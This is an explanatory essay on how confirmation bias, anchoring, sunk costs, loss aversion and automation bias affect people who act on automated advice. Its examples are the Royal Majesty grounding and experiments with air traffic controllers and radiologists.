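# Confirmation bias, anchoring, sunk costs and loss aversion in people advised by automated systems

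## The four biases and how they are measured

Confirmation bias, anchoring, the sunk-cost fallacy and loss aversion are four systematic errors of human judgment. Much of the classic evidence for them comes from people working alone on number puzzles, gambles and imaginary purchases. But people who steer ships, fly aircraft or run industrial plants often decide with a computer's recommendation in front of them. A ship's officer has a predicted passing distance for an approaching tanker, a pilot has a suggested route around a storm, and a plant operator has a diagnosis next to the alarm. A decision aid is any such system, with or without AI, that supplies a recommendation, diagnosis, forecast or alarm and leaves the final decision to a person (the operator).

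A bias can enter that decision at four steps. The operator usually has an opinion before the advice arrives, then sees the advice, may check it against other information, and finally decides whether to change course.

### The four biases

Nickerson (1998) defines confirmation bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes, usually without noticing. Suppose a plant operator thinks that a feed pump has failed, while the automated aid's diagnosis is a blocked valve downstream of the pump. The operator looks up the flow rate, finds it low, and takes this as support for the pump failure. But a blocked valve would lower the flow too. Nickerson explains the mistake with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. For low flow the ratio is close to 1, so the reading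 should barely change the operator's opinion. It would be much better to check the pressure between the pump and the valve, since a blockage raises it and a pump failure lowers it.

Confirmation bias can enter before the advice, when the operator picks which gauges to look at, and again when the operator checks the advice. It can also favour the aid, because an operator who has already accepted its valve diagnosis can read low flow as support for that diagnosis.

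Confirmation bias is hard to measure. In a 1960 task that Nickerson describes, the psychologist Peter Wason gave people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to find the rule behind them by proposing other triplets. People who guessed "successive even numbers" typically proposed more successive even numbers, heard "yes" each time, and never found out that the rule was broader. Another psychologist, Wetherick, objected that we can't infer people's intentions from the triplets they choose. Someone who proposes 3-5-7 may want to confirm "numbers increasing by two" or to rule out "ascending even numbers". Similarly, when an operator checks one gauge and not another, we can't tell from that choice alone whether they are trying to confirm a hypothesis or rule one out.

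Anchoring occurs when a value or option someone saw earlier influences their judgment more than the information in it warrants. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, demonstrated this by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of people, asking whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asking them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

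That result is very clean because a number from a wheel of fortune has no bearing on the United Nations and should not influence the estimate. An aid's number normally deserves some influence. A closer parallel at sea would be an officer who sees a predicted passing distance of 1.0 nautical mile, learns that the aid was using the other ship's old heading, and still estimates 1.2, while a colleague who never saw the display estimates 2.0. Here the officer becomes anchored when first seeing the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach and colleagues, 2026) treats machine advice as an anchor in this sense, and adds that its influence can carry over into later decisions. But the operator's own first estimate can also be the anchor, and then the same bias makes the operator move too little towards good advice.

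The sunk-cost fallacy and loss aversion mostly matter at the last step, when the operator decides whether to change course. *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) separates the sunk-cost effect from the sunk-cost fallacy, terms that economists often use interchangeably. Let P(r) be the probability that someone chooses an option after sinking an amount r of money, time or effort into it, where the spending does not change what the option is worth to them. The person shows the effect if P(r) is greater than P(0). The fallacy also requires that the past spending changes the choice without good reason. In the paper's version, the person wrongly believes that the option they have invested in is the better one.

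A ship's master is 300 miles into a 400-mile passage when an automated aid recommends turning back. The master might reasonably carry on because the destination is 100 miles away and the home port is 300, which affects the rest of the voyage. But if the master carries on because turning back would waste the fuel already burned, that is the sunk cost fallacy. An observer who sees only that the ship carried on cannot tell which reason the master had.

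To get around this, Ronayne and colleagues designed a choice in which people had no good financial reason to keep what they had. Online participants counted letters in blocks of Latin text, and those who did well earned a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning 10 dollars. They then got an unexpected offer to swap it for a ticket with a 20% chance of the same prize. Of 268 people, 23% kept the worse ticket, compared with 7% of a group of 197 who had received it for nothing. The endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because you own it, therefore explains about a third of the refusals to swap, and the remaining 16 percentage points are associated with having worked for the ticket.

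Loss aversion is giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Prospect theory represents it with a value function that is steeper for losses than for gains. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026), which gives tests of bias to language models, describes the usual test as whether someone rejects a gamble with a positive expected value because it involves a possible loss. An even chance of winning 110 dollars or losing 100 is worth 5 dollars on average, and plenty of people would turn it down. For a pilot, the gamble might be a reroute with equal chances of arriving 12 minutes early or 10 minutes late, where the scheduled arrival time is the reference point that separates gains from losses. The reroute saves a minute on average, so a pilot who refuses it may be loss averse. But refusing is sensible if the pilot knows that the delay would make forty passengers miss their connections,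 while arriving early would only mean a longer wait at the gate, because the loss is then larger than the gain.

### Automation bias, omission errors and commission errors

Automation bias is relying on a decision aid instead of checking other available information. The term describes a behaviour without specifying its cause, so it doesn't belong on the same list as the four biases.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it. A commission error is acting on the aid's wrong advice although other information contradicts it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) illustrates omission with a pilot on autopilot who fails to correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter and the flight plan plainly disagree. For commission, it cites a 1992 simulator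 study of an engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them complied despite contrary indications in the cockpit. With a traditional checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine. Pilots evidently make this mistake without automation too, so the 75% should be read against that 25%.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, measured both errors in a simplified flight task. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and half of them had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92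 of the six wrong instructions. There is no comparison figure because the other students had no instructions to follow. Skitka had told the students that the monitor was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so the monitor deserved no weight when it conflicted with them.

Students with the monitor nevertheless did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with about 84 for students without it. The aid caused new errors but prevented more than it caused. An operator who can't check everything is not obviously wrong to rely on such an aid.

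Several causes could produce the same commission error. The operator might anchor on the aid's diagnosis, or might already suspect that fault and stop looking once the aid displays it. If the wrong advice is to press on, a master who hates to waste the miles already covered will find it easy to accept. Or the operator might be busy with other tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency about automation occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Skitka's results fit this fairly well. Students who agreed that the monitor let them off-load responsibility made more errors of omission (correlation 0.44) and commission (0.66), but a correlation across 39 people can't rule out the other causes. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review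 of 35 studies, likewise attribute the behaviour partly to limits of attention and partly to how people decide, and count confirmation bias among the contributors.

Recording what the operator looked at can help narrow down the cause. Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when the operator never consults the contradicting evidence and strong when the operator has attended to it and follows the aid anyway. Inattention can explain the weak form but is a poor explanation of the strong one. They also insist that the evidence must be accessible in practice, meaning that someone with the operator's training could have recognised the contradiction with reasonable effort. A correct reading four menus deep during an emergency, with nobody free to look for it, does not meet that condition.

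### How far the advice moves a judgment

When the judgment is a number, researchers can measure how far people move towards the advice. They ask for a first estimate, show the advice, and ask for a final estimate. The weight of advice is then

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose an officer estimates that another ship will pass at 2.0 nautical miles, the aid displays 1.0, and the officer then revises the estimate to 1.4. The weight is (1.4 − 2.0) / (1.0 − 2.0) = 0.6, so the officer moved 60% of the way to the aid's figure. A weight of 0 means that the officer kept the original estimate, and a weight of 1 means that the officer adopted the aid's figure.

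The formula works poorly when the first estimate and the advice are close together. If the officer's first estimate is 2.0, the aid displays 1.9 and the officer goes down to 1.7, the weight is 3. If the aid also displays 2.0, the weight can't be calculated. How researchers handle such cases affects the result. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a study of forecasting with several advisers, dropped cases in which the advice and first forecast were less than five units apart and forced the remaining weights into the range from 0 to 1. The averages were 0.38 for a company's AI, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. Fitting a single weight to all the rounds, which gives large disagreements more influence, produced 0.65 for the company's AI and 0.55 for the personal AI. This reversed the order of the two AIs, though the uncertainty ranges around the fitted weights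 overlap a great deal. Small differences in this measure are probably not meaningful.

When people choose between categories, such as "pump" or "valve", researchers can't measure how far an answer moves toward the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the usual substitute, the switch fraction, which is how often people drop their initial answer and adopt the advice. This measure also requires the initial answer, because without it researchers can't tell whether an operator who agrees with an aid deferred to it or reached the same answer alone. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) therefore leave out every case in which the initial answer and the advice agree, and count only what people do when one is right and the other wrong.

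None of these numbers shows a bias by itself, because whether 0.6 is too much or too little depends on how accurate the officer and the aid are. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess high or low, each estimate should be weighted in inverse proportion to the square of its typical error. When the two are equally accurate, the aid's estimate should get a weight of 0.5. If the aid's typical error is half the officer's, the right weight is 0.8, and an officer at 0.6 has moved too little. If the aid's typical error is twice the officer's, the right weight is 0.2, and an officer at 0.6 has moved much too far.

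### What the evidence warrants

The same reasoning applies to a diagnosis. Suppose the fault is in either the pump or the valve, and the operator is 70% sure that it's the pump. An independent aid, which is right 90% of the time whichever part is faulty, indicates the valve. How sure should the operator now be that it's the pump?

It helps to imagine 1,000 situations like this one:

- In 700 of them the pump is at fault, and the aid wrongly indicates the valve in 70.
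- In the other 300 the valve is at fault, and the aid correctly indicates it in 270.
- So the aid indicates the valve 340 times, and in 70 of those the fault is really the pump.

Confidence in the pump should therefore fall from 70% to 70/340, or about 21%. If the aid is right only 60% of the time, it wrongly indicates the valve in 280 situations and correctly in 180, so confidence in the pump should fall only to 280/460, or about 61%. Both results follow from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. With these two faults, the operator should change their answer only if the aid is right more than 70% of the time, which is how often the operator expects to be right.

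An operator who keeps their judgment about the pump when the 60% aid disagrees is right to do so, even if it looks like confirmation bias. Changing that judgment when the 90% aid disagrees is also the right decision, although the new judgment will be wrong about one time in five. Researchers who collect only those cases will see operators overruling a correct judgment because of a computer.

This is a problem for part of Jovchevski and colleagues' argument. They consider the objection that it may be rational to follow an aid against one's own assessment when one isn't very sure of that assessment. They reply that trust is miscalibrated when it exceeds what the system's capabilities warrant, whatever the user's confidence, and that the outcomes of decisions reveal this. But single outcomes don't reveal it, as the two-fault example shows. Their best example is a loan officer who knows that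 an AI's training data contained too few people with irregular incomes, yet defers to it about such an applicant because it has generally been accurate. This does look like a bias, because the officer relies on the AI's overall accuracy instead of its lower accuracy for this kind of applicant.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, reports that over-reliance is commonly defined as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that these definitions mix up two failings. People can follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or they can follow it about the right number of times but on the wrong occasions because they can't tell good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues compare people with a rational decision-maker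 who has the same information, and calculate how much each failing worsens decisions.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that was right on 75% of trials. They overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice on 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. They therefore rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the incorrect advice, a small difference. They also accepted incorrect advice on about 15% of all trials, which is substantial over-reliance by the common definition. Yet they would have done better by always following the AI. Richer displays raised the share of appropriate responses from 61.8% to 66.9% because people followed the AI more often, not because they got better at spotting its mistakes.

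Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, made the Bayesian comparison with 227 professional radiologists, who judged chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but access to it did not improve their average accuracy. Accuracy here means agreement with a panel of five experienced radiologists, because most of these chest conditions have no definitive test. The radiologists shifted towards the AI, but not far enough, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They reserve "automation bias" for the opposite error, giving an AI's information too much weight relative to one's own.

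The radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same X-ray. In the two-fault example, if the 90% aid had independently agreed with the operator about the pump, confidence should have risen from 70% to about 95%. But if the aid only processed the operator's gauge reading in the same way the operator did, its agreement would add no information and confidence should stay at 70%.

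### Accidents, simulators and online experiments

Accident reports cover trained people making decisions with lives at stake, and often establish in detail what the displays showed and what the crew did. In the 2003 Iraq War, US Patriot missile batteries mistakenly fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the case as automation bias, because the operators acted on the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were incorrect. An investigation can establish that sequence, but not what the same operators would have done without the classification, or how many other crews trusted a doubtful display and came to no harm, since nobody investigates those cases. Motives are even harder to establish. Ronayne and colleagues make a related complaint about field data on sunk costs, which usually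 allow too many other explanations for the same behaviour.

In a simulator, researchers can compare how participants respond to the same failure with and without the aid, and can log which instruments they check. These studies are usually less realistic, though. Skitka's participants were students, and their monitor failed on 12 events out of 100, far more often than would be acceptable in an airliner's warning system. People who meet frequent failures may learn to check more than they would at work. Professionals are expensive to recruit, so studies that use them tend to be small or to test each person several times. Agarwal and colleagues tested each radiologist several times. A radiologist who has already committed to a diagnosis may stick to it when shown the AI's opinion, so in one version of the experiment the researchers left at least two weeks before anyone saw the same patient again.

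Online experiments allow larger samples and much tighter control. Ronayne and colleagues recruited 528 people and gave them a choice with one plainly better option, which ship's masters never get. They note that data from such online samples can be noisier, which is part of why they recruited so many. They also used real payments in the main test, because much earlier work on sunk costs had asked people what they would do in imaginary situations. The stakes were still small, since the better ticket was worth an extra dollar on average. Some online studies are also small, such as the one by von Felten and colleagues, in which 46 lay people used an AI tool to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. This design can isolate how the advice changes an answer, but it doesn't show whether a doctor with a real patient would respond in the same way.

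## The grounding of the Royal Majesty: confirmation bias on a ship's bridge

On the night of 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought they were in the shipping lanes, about 17 miles away. No one was injured, but repairs and lost revenue cost about 7 million dollars. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Experienced officers, in clear weather, kept believing an electronic map while the evidence against it grew. That looks a lot like confirmation bias, although the NTSB does not use the term and writes of a bias towards the map display.

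### How the ship lost its position

The ship left port at noon on 9 June. About 52 minutes later the cable to its GPS antenna came loose, and after a brief recovery the receiver lost the satellites for good. It switched to dead reckoning, which calculates a position from the last known position, the ship's speed and its heading, without correcting for sideways drift caused by wind and current. A wind from the east-north-east was pushing the ship sideways, and Degani's *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty* puts the resulting error at about half a mile per hour.

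The receiver chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch, and showed "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (no valid satellite solution) on its small screen. It was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally worked. The receiver had a connection for a louder external alarm, but the installer had not used it.

The receiver kept sending positions to the autopilot, with a code marking them as invalid. But the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to read that code, because they didn't expect a GPS receiver to send anything except satellite positions, so it steered by the dead-reckoning positions. The radar screen also used them to place the ship on an electronic map of the planned route and its buoys, which showed the ship on course all the way to the shoal.

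The autopilot also did its own dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the result was more than 200 metres from the GPS position. But after the signal was lost, both calculations used the same speed and heading, so they still agreed 30 hours later, when the ship was about 15 miles from its calculated position. During earlier, shorter losses of signal, the map had jumped around and the alarm had usually sounded, so the officers had come to treat a steady map and a silent alarm as signs that the GPS was working.

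The ship's navigation automation was designed in the 1980s and was not AI. It followed a programmed route and compared numbers with fixed limits. The map was still a decision aid, because the officers had to decide whether to believe it.

### The missed cues

Every hour the officers copied a position from the GPS receiver onto a paper chart, believing it came from satellites. The only sign on the receiver that it didn't was the letters "DR" and "SOL", which were much smaller than the position digits. All the officers testified that they never saw these letters, although they knew what they meant. Poor design best explains this, because people can overlook tiny letters without any wish to confirm a belief.

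A Loran-C receiver, which finds a ship's position from radio stations on land, was next to the GPS receiver. It was working and showed the true position after the grounding. The second officer, who was on watch that night, regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed and did not use it to check the GPS, which is an example of automation bias. The NTSB suggests that more than three years of reliable GPS had made the check seem unnecessary.

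The chief officer, who had the previous watch, testified that he did compare the two receivers, at 5 pm and 6 pm, and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, because the ship was already about 14 miles off its route. Even a one-mile difference was more than the roughly 500 metres the ship's navigator expected near the US coast. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. Perhaps the chief officer glanced at the Loran-C and saw the agreement he expected, but his testimony can't establish that.

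At about 6:45 pm the chief officer was expecting the radar to pick up the BA buoy, which marked the entrance to the lanes. An echo appeared at the right time, bearing and distance, and fell on the map's symbol for BA. It probably came from a different buoy, AR, which marked a wreck 15 miles west-south-west of BA. By coincidence, the ship had drifted about the same distance in the same direction. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying the buoy by eye, and he later said that the GPS and the map had made this unnecessary.

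His belief was reasonable. The radar echo did not depend on the GPS, so it was an independent test of the map, and if the ship had been off course by almost any other amount, the echo would have missed the symbol. The match was therefore strong evidence that the ship was on course. His reason for not needing to see the buoy is much weaker, because he relied on the GPS to confirm the buoy when he should have used the buoy to check the GPS. He trusted the display too much, though bad luck contributed more to the grounding. When the master phoned ten minutes after the ship had passed the buoy, the chief officer did not mention that he hadn't identified it by eye.

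The second officer took over at 8 pm, believing that the ship was in the lanes. At about 8:30 a lookout reported a yellow light to port, and soon afterwards both lookouts reported several high red lights. He acknowledged the reports but took no action. The yellow light was weak evidence that the ship was off course, since the buoys along the lanes also had yellow lights. The red lights were much stronger evidence, because they were on radio towers on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the lanes, and ships in the lanes don't normally see them. Confirmation bias could explain why he didn't act, but so could trust in the map or plain inattention, and his recorded statements about the lights don't show which explanation is right.

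The ship should have passed the next buoy, BB, at about 9:20. The second officer did not find it by eye or on radar, but when the master phoned at about 9:45 to ask whether he had seen it, he said yes. He said so again when the master came to the bridge at about 10. He later testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy".

The officer's response to the missing buoy is the best evidence of confirmation bias in the accident. On earlier trips he had seen the buoys both by eye and on radar, so failing to see one was a reason to doubt the map. He noticed that it was missing but explained its absence in a way that was consistent with the map. The bias does not explain his false report, because he could have been sure of his position and still told the master that he hadn't seen the buoy. He may have been reluctant to admit a doubt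 because he had been standing watches alone on this ship for only about three weeks, but that is a guess.

The false report also removed the master's best chance of catching the error. He looked at the positions on the paper chart and the radar map, which agreed because both came from the GPS. He took the two buoy sightings as further confirmation. Johnson, Shea and Holloway, in *The Role of Trust and Interaction in Global Positioning System Related Accidents*, call the ship's backup sources "skin deep". Each officer could assume that a colleague was using something other than the GPS.

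A few minutes after the master left the bridge at about 10:10, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged this too, but the ship sailed through it and grounded at 10:25. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the US Coast Guard, notes that the chart showed no shallow water there for a ship in the lane. The second officer may have been discounting evidence against his belief, or may barely have taken it in. The design of the display doesn't explain this well, because the lookout had told him directly. The depth alarm should also have warned him, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but the crew had left it at its harbour setting of 0 metres instead of 3. That was a procedural error that can be explained without any of the biases.

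### The hindsight objection

Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, object to judging the officers by a list of missed cues. They argue that saying what the officers should have done does not explain what they did. Anyone who knows that the ship ended up on a shoal can pick out the observations that pointed there, but the officers met them one at a time, over many hours, on what seemed a routine trip. Lützhöft and Dekker start instead from "local rationality", the principle that people do what is reasonable given their knowledge, goals and limited resources.

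The complaint applies well beyond ships. Woods and Cook give an early example in *Perspectives on Human Error*. In 1796, the astronomer Maskelyne fired an assistant whose observations did not match his own. The astronomer Bessel later studied the case and found systematic causes for the mismatch.

One way to test the objection is to ask whether an officer could have recognised each cue as important at the time, from what he knew or from the rules on the bridge.

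The objection succeeds for the GPS display. Lützhöft and Dekker note that the warning letters were about one-sixth the size of the position digits, and that the chirp came during or soon after a busy departure. The information was available, but an officer would have had to be looking for it. The objection also succeeds for the first buoy, where the chief officer's evidence did favour his conclusion.

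The NTSB's own list shows some hindsight. According to the list, the second officer would have detected Nantucket if he had switched his radar from the 6-mile to the 12-mile range when the lookouts reported the red lights. But the ship was then nearly two hours from the shoal at 14 knots, and Degani puts the island about 25 miles away, so the longer range would have shown it only shortly before the grounding. At 8:42 pm a fishing boat began trying to call the cruise ship by radio, and a second boat then gave the ship's true position. The NTSB does accept that the second officer could reasonably ignore these calls, partly because the position was so far from where he thought he was.

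The objection is less convincing about the Loran-C. Lützhöft and Dekker say that the meaning of a difference between two sets of coordinates is very hard to see without plotting them. That is fair for a few hundred metres, but by the first buoy the ship was 15 miles from its GPS position, or about 18 minutes of longitude. An officer who read both displays should have noticed. Lützhöft and Dekker's better explanation for why the second officer never looked is that everyone he worked with trusted the GPS, and neither the master's written procedures nor the company's circular told officers to compare it with the Loran-C.

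Lützhöft and Dekker's account is weakest for the second officer's last two hours. They maintain that he overlooked no warnings, because he perceived none. They say that lookouts report everything, and that a visit from the master and possibly a radio call distracted him. They add that he expected nothing to be wrong and judged new information in that light, and that people quickly rationalise the absence of something they expected to see. But this describes confirmation bias, which makes his behaviour understandable without showing that he weighed the evidence correctly.

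The officers had reason at the time to treat the missing buoy as important. A guide posted on the bridge before the accident told them to notify the master immediately if they failed to sight a navigation mark by the expected time.

Some invented numbers illustrate how far his confidence should have fallen. Suppose he began 99% sure that the ship was in the lanes. Suppose the red lights were 50 times as likely, and a missing buoy 10 times as likely, if the ship was far to the west. If the two cues were independent, he should have been about 66% sure after the lights and about 17% sure after the missing buoy. Even if he began 99.9% sure, he should have ended at about 67%, with a one in three chance that the ship was far off course. He could have checked the Loran-C by taking a short walk to the chart room. But an officer who finds a separate excuse for each cue returns to 99% every time and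 sees no reason to check.

*When Technology Leads Us Astray* (2007) makes a harsher criticism, that the NTSB held the mariners solely responsible and did not investigate the people behind the technology. This is inaccurate. The NTSB's statement of probable cause includes the design of the bridge system and the cruise line's failure to train its officers, and the agency made recommendations to the manufacturers of the GPS receiver and the autopilot.

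### What one accident can show about a bias

The grounding shows that a licensed, rested officer in good weather can notice evidence against his belief and explain it away, even with a ship at stake. Like the Patriot missile case, it can't show how often this happens or what the same people would have done without the display.

The evidence about what the officers were thinking is also thin. It comes from testimony they gave within a week of the grounding, when they had good reason to defend themselves. The ship grounded in international waters, so the NTSB had no authority to investigate on its own. It took part in the Coast Guard's inquiry but could not call witnesses or demand records itself.

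Another problem is that the second officer's belief that the ship was on course came from the display, so confirmation bias and trust in the display would both have led him to keep that belief. If he had suspected that the ship was too far west while the map showed it on course, confirmation bias would have favoured his suspicion and trust in the display would have favoured the map. Experiments can create that conflict by recording people's own judgment before showing them advice that contradicts it.

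## Air traffic controllers shown their own solutions as computer advice

In an experiment by Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), reported in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, air traffic controllers made their own judgments before getting computer advice, unlike the crew of the Royal Majesty. The researchers recorded how the controllers solved a problem by themselves, and later gave them advice that either matched their own solution or differed from it.

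The problem was a conflict between two aircraft. Controllers of high-altitude traffic must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. When two aircraft are converging, the controller can turn one of them, change its speed or send it to another altitude. There are usually several safe solutions, because aircraft A can pass ahead of B or behind it, and the controller can arrange either by instructing A, B or both. Often no single solution is best, since one may add fewer miles while another needs less monitoring afterwards.

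### The experiment

The fullest account is a thesis by Westin (2017), *Strategic Conformance*. The title is the researchers' term for how closely an aid's way of solving problems matches the operator's. The participants were 16 controllers from Shannon in Ireland, including three trainees near the end of their training.

In the first week, the controllers solved conflicts by hand in a simulator. Each run lasted two minutes at four times real speed and contained one planned conflict among other traffic. All the aircraft stayed at one altitude, so the controllers could only use turns and speed changes. Each controller saw four different conflicts four times each. The researchers rotated the map and renamed the waypoints so that the controllers wouldn't notice the repeats.

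The researchers spent the next two weeks turning the recordings into advice. In the fourth week, the controllers faced the same conflicts again, this time with an aid that the researchers described as automated. It displayed a suggested turn or speed change, which the controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject. Half of the suggestions exactly replayed what that controller had done in the same scenario. The other half replayed a colleague's solution, which was also safe but differed in, for example, which aircraft to instruct or which way to turn it.

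The aid contained no conflict-solving algorithm, so this is evidence about advice that people believed came from a computer, not about AI. The controllers knew the advice would always solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way. Afterwards they said they hadn't recognised any of it as their own.

Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions (192 of 256) and 56.6% of their colleagues' (145 of 256). They also rated their agreement with their own solutions about half a standard deviation higher and responded to them faster, in 4.9 seconds on average instead of 5.9.

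The amount of traffic affected acceptance about as much as whether the advice matched the controller's own solution. Controllers accepted 74.6% of all advice in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin first suggests that busy controllers may have stopped evaluating the advice too early, but later concludes that they evaluated it adequately and used the quiet scenarios to try out alternatives. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because all the advice was safe and accepting it unchecked did no harm.

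### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

The researchers were most surprised that controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions. The controllers may have distrusted the computer, which would be close to algorithm aversion (preferring a human's judgment, or one's own, to an algorithm that performs better). Or they may not have solved the same conflict the same way each time. Distrust could explain these rejections but not the gap between the 75.0% and 56.6% acceptance rates, because the controllers thought all the advice came from the same computer.

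Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, looked into both explanations with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. To test distrust, they told the five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from another controller and the rest from automation. These controllers accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, which left too few rejections to compare. In a questionnaire, they rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer and more like their own solutions, although the solutions were identical. Two of the five also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

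The evidence for inconsistency is better. Westin re-examined the solutions the Shannon controllers had produced by hand, and counted a controller as consistent if they did the same thing at least three times out of four. In one conflict, ten of the 16 were consistent about whether to instruct one aircraft or both, but only one controller was consistent about which aircraft to instruct, whether to change its heading or speed, and in which direction. Controllers were usually more consistent about the broad outcome. In another conflict, for example, all 16 consistently had the same aircraft pass ahead.

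Inconsistency could explain why controllers rejected 25% of their own replayed solutions. Suppose a controller uses one method three times out of four and a second method the rest of the time. If the replay is a random pick from those solutions, the chance that it matches what the controller would choose today is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%. The controller would prefer something else 37.5% of the time, which is more than the 25% rejected. Some controllers may also have seen their first solution work out badly and learned from it.

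Westin and colleagues conclude only that inconsistency could have caused the rejections. They don't report whether the less consistent controllers rejected more of their own solutions.

The follow-up also gave only weak support to the original finding. The nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 matching suggestions and 12 of 18 non-matching ones, a difference of two decisions that could easily be chance. The experienced controllers accepted nearly every suggestion. The researchers also defined "matching" more loosely, using each controller's typical solution instead of an exact replay.

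### Advice from a machine-learning aid

A later project, MAHALO, used actual machine learning and was part of SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic control. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analyses data from 32 of them. Most were very experienced, with averages of 21 years in the Italian group and 17 in the Swedish one.

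Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an AI agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a turn when two aircraft were in conflict. The proposals came in three versions:

- Personal advice followed the controller's own earlier solutions.
- Group advice came from a model trained on many controllers' solutions.
- Optimised advice came from a model that used no controllers' solutions and instead learned to keep aircraft apart with small detours.

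The researchers had too little data to train a reliable model of each controller, so they built the personal advice from patterns they found in that controller's solutions. They also varied how much the aid explained. At the lowest level, it showed only the proposed heading. The next level added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the highest also added text that included the aid's target passing distance.

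The results were mixed. The paper gives no standardised effect sizes, but it reports how far controllers changed the planned passing distance before using the advice. In one conflict, the Swedish controllers changed it by an average of 0.70 nautical miles for personal advice, 1.45 for group advice and 2.02 for optimised advice, while the Italian controllers changed it by 1.62, 1.52 and 0.54 respectively. The Italian controllers also rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the personal advice was.

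That last result suggests that the personal advice didn't match what the Italian controllers preferred. The researchers had only six solutions per controller for each conflict, and most controllers varied which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it or how much room they left. So MAHALO is a poor test of how controllers would respond to accurate personal advice.

The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy it came early, proposed a turn of about 15 degrees and aimed for a passing distance of 6.6 miles in that conflict. In Sweden it came much later and aimed for 10.7 miles, more than twice the required minimum. Controllers could reasonably like the Italian advice and correct the Swedish advice, regardless of how they would have solved the conflict themselves.

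Preferred passing distance also mattered in other comparisons. For the second Italian conflict, the researchers split the controllers by how close their usual passing distance was to the optimised advice. With the fullest explanation, the median change was 0 miles in the closer half and 2.57 miles in the other half. More explanation did not make controllers more positive about the advice overall. The researchers think stating the target distance helped controllers notice when it differed from the one they wanted.

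### Confirmation bias or a sensible preference?

The Shannon result doesn't show confirmation bias, even though the controllers favoured advice that agreed with them. Confirmation bias is about how people handle evidence for and against a belief. Only one diagnosis could be right in the example of the pump and the valve, but here both solutions were safe, so a controller who turned down a colleague's solution hadn't misjudged any evidence about which one would work. The controllers also accepted more than half of their colleagues' solutions, so they weren't closed to other methods.

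The controllers may also not have had a belief to confirm. The researchers wanted the advice to appear before the controllers had solved the conflict. The experienced Swedish controllers saw it 20 seconds into the run, but when working by hand they had first acted after 53 seconds on average. A controller may settle on a solution well before acting on it, but some probably saw the advice before they had a firm opinion.

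A familiar solution is also quicker to check. A controller who has often turned one aircraft behind another knows roughly where both will end up. The Shannon controllers responded to matching advice about 1.3 seconds faster in busy traffic and 0.7 seconds faster in quiet traffic, which fits this explanation, although the difference between the two figures was not statistically significant. With 15 seconds to decide, it is sensible to accept a solution only if you can check it. But confirmation bias could also produce faster responses, because people may check less carefully when they like the answer, and the response times don't show which explanation is right.

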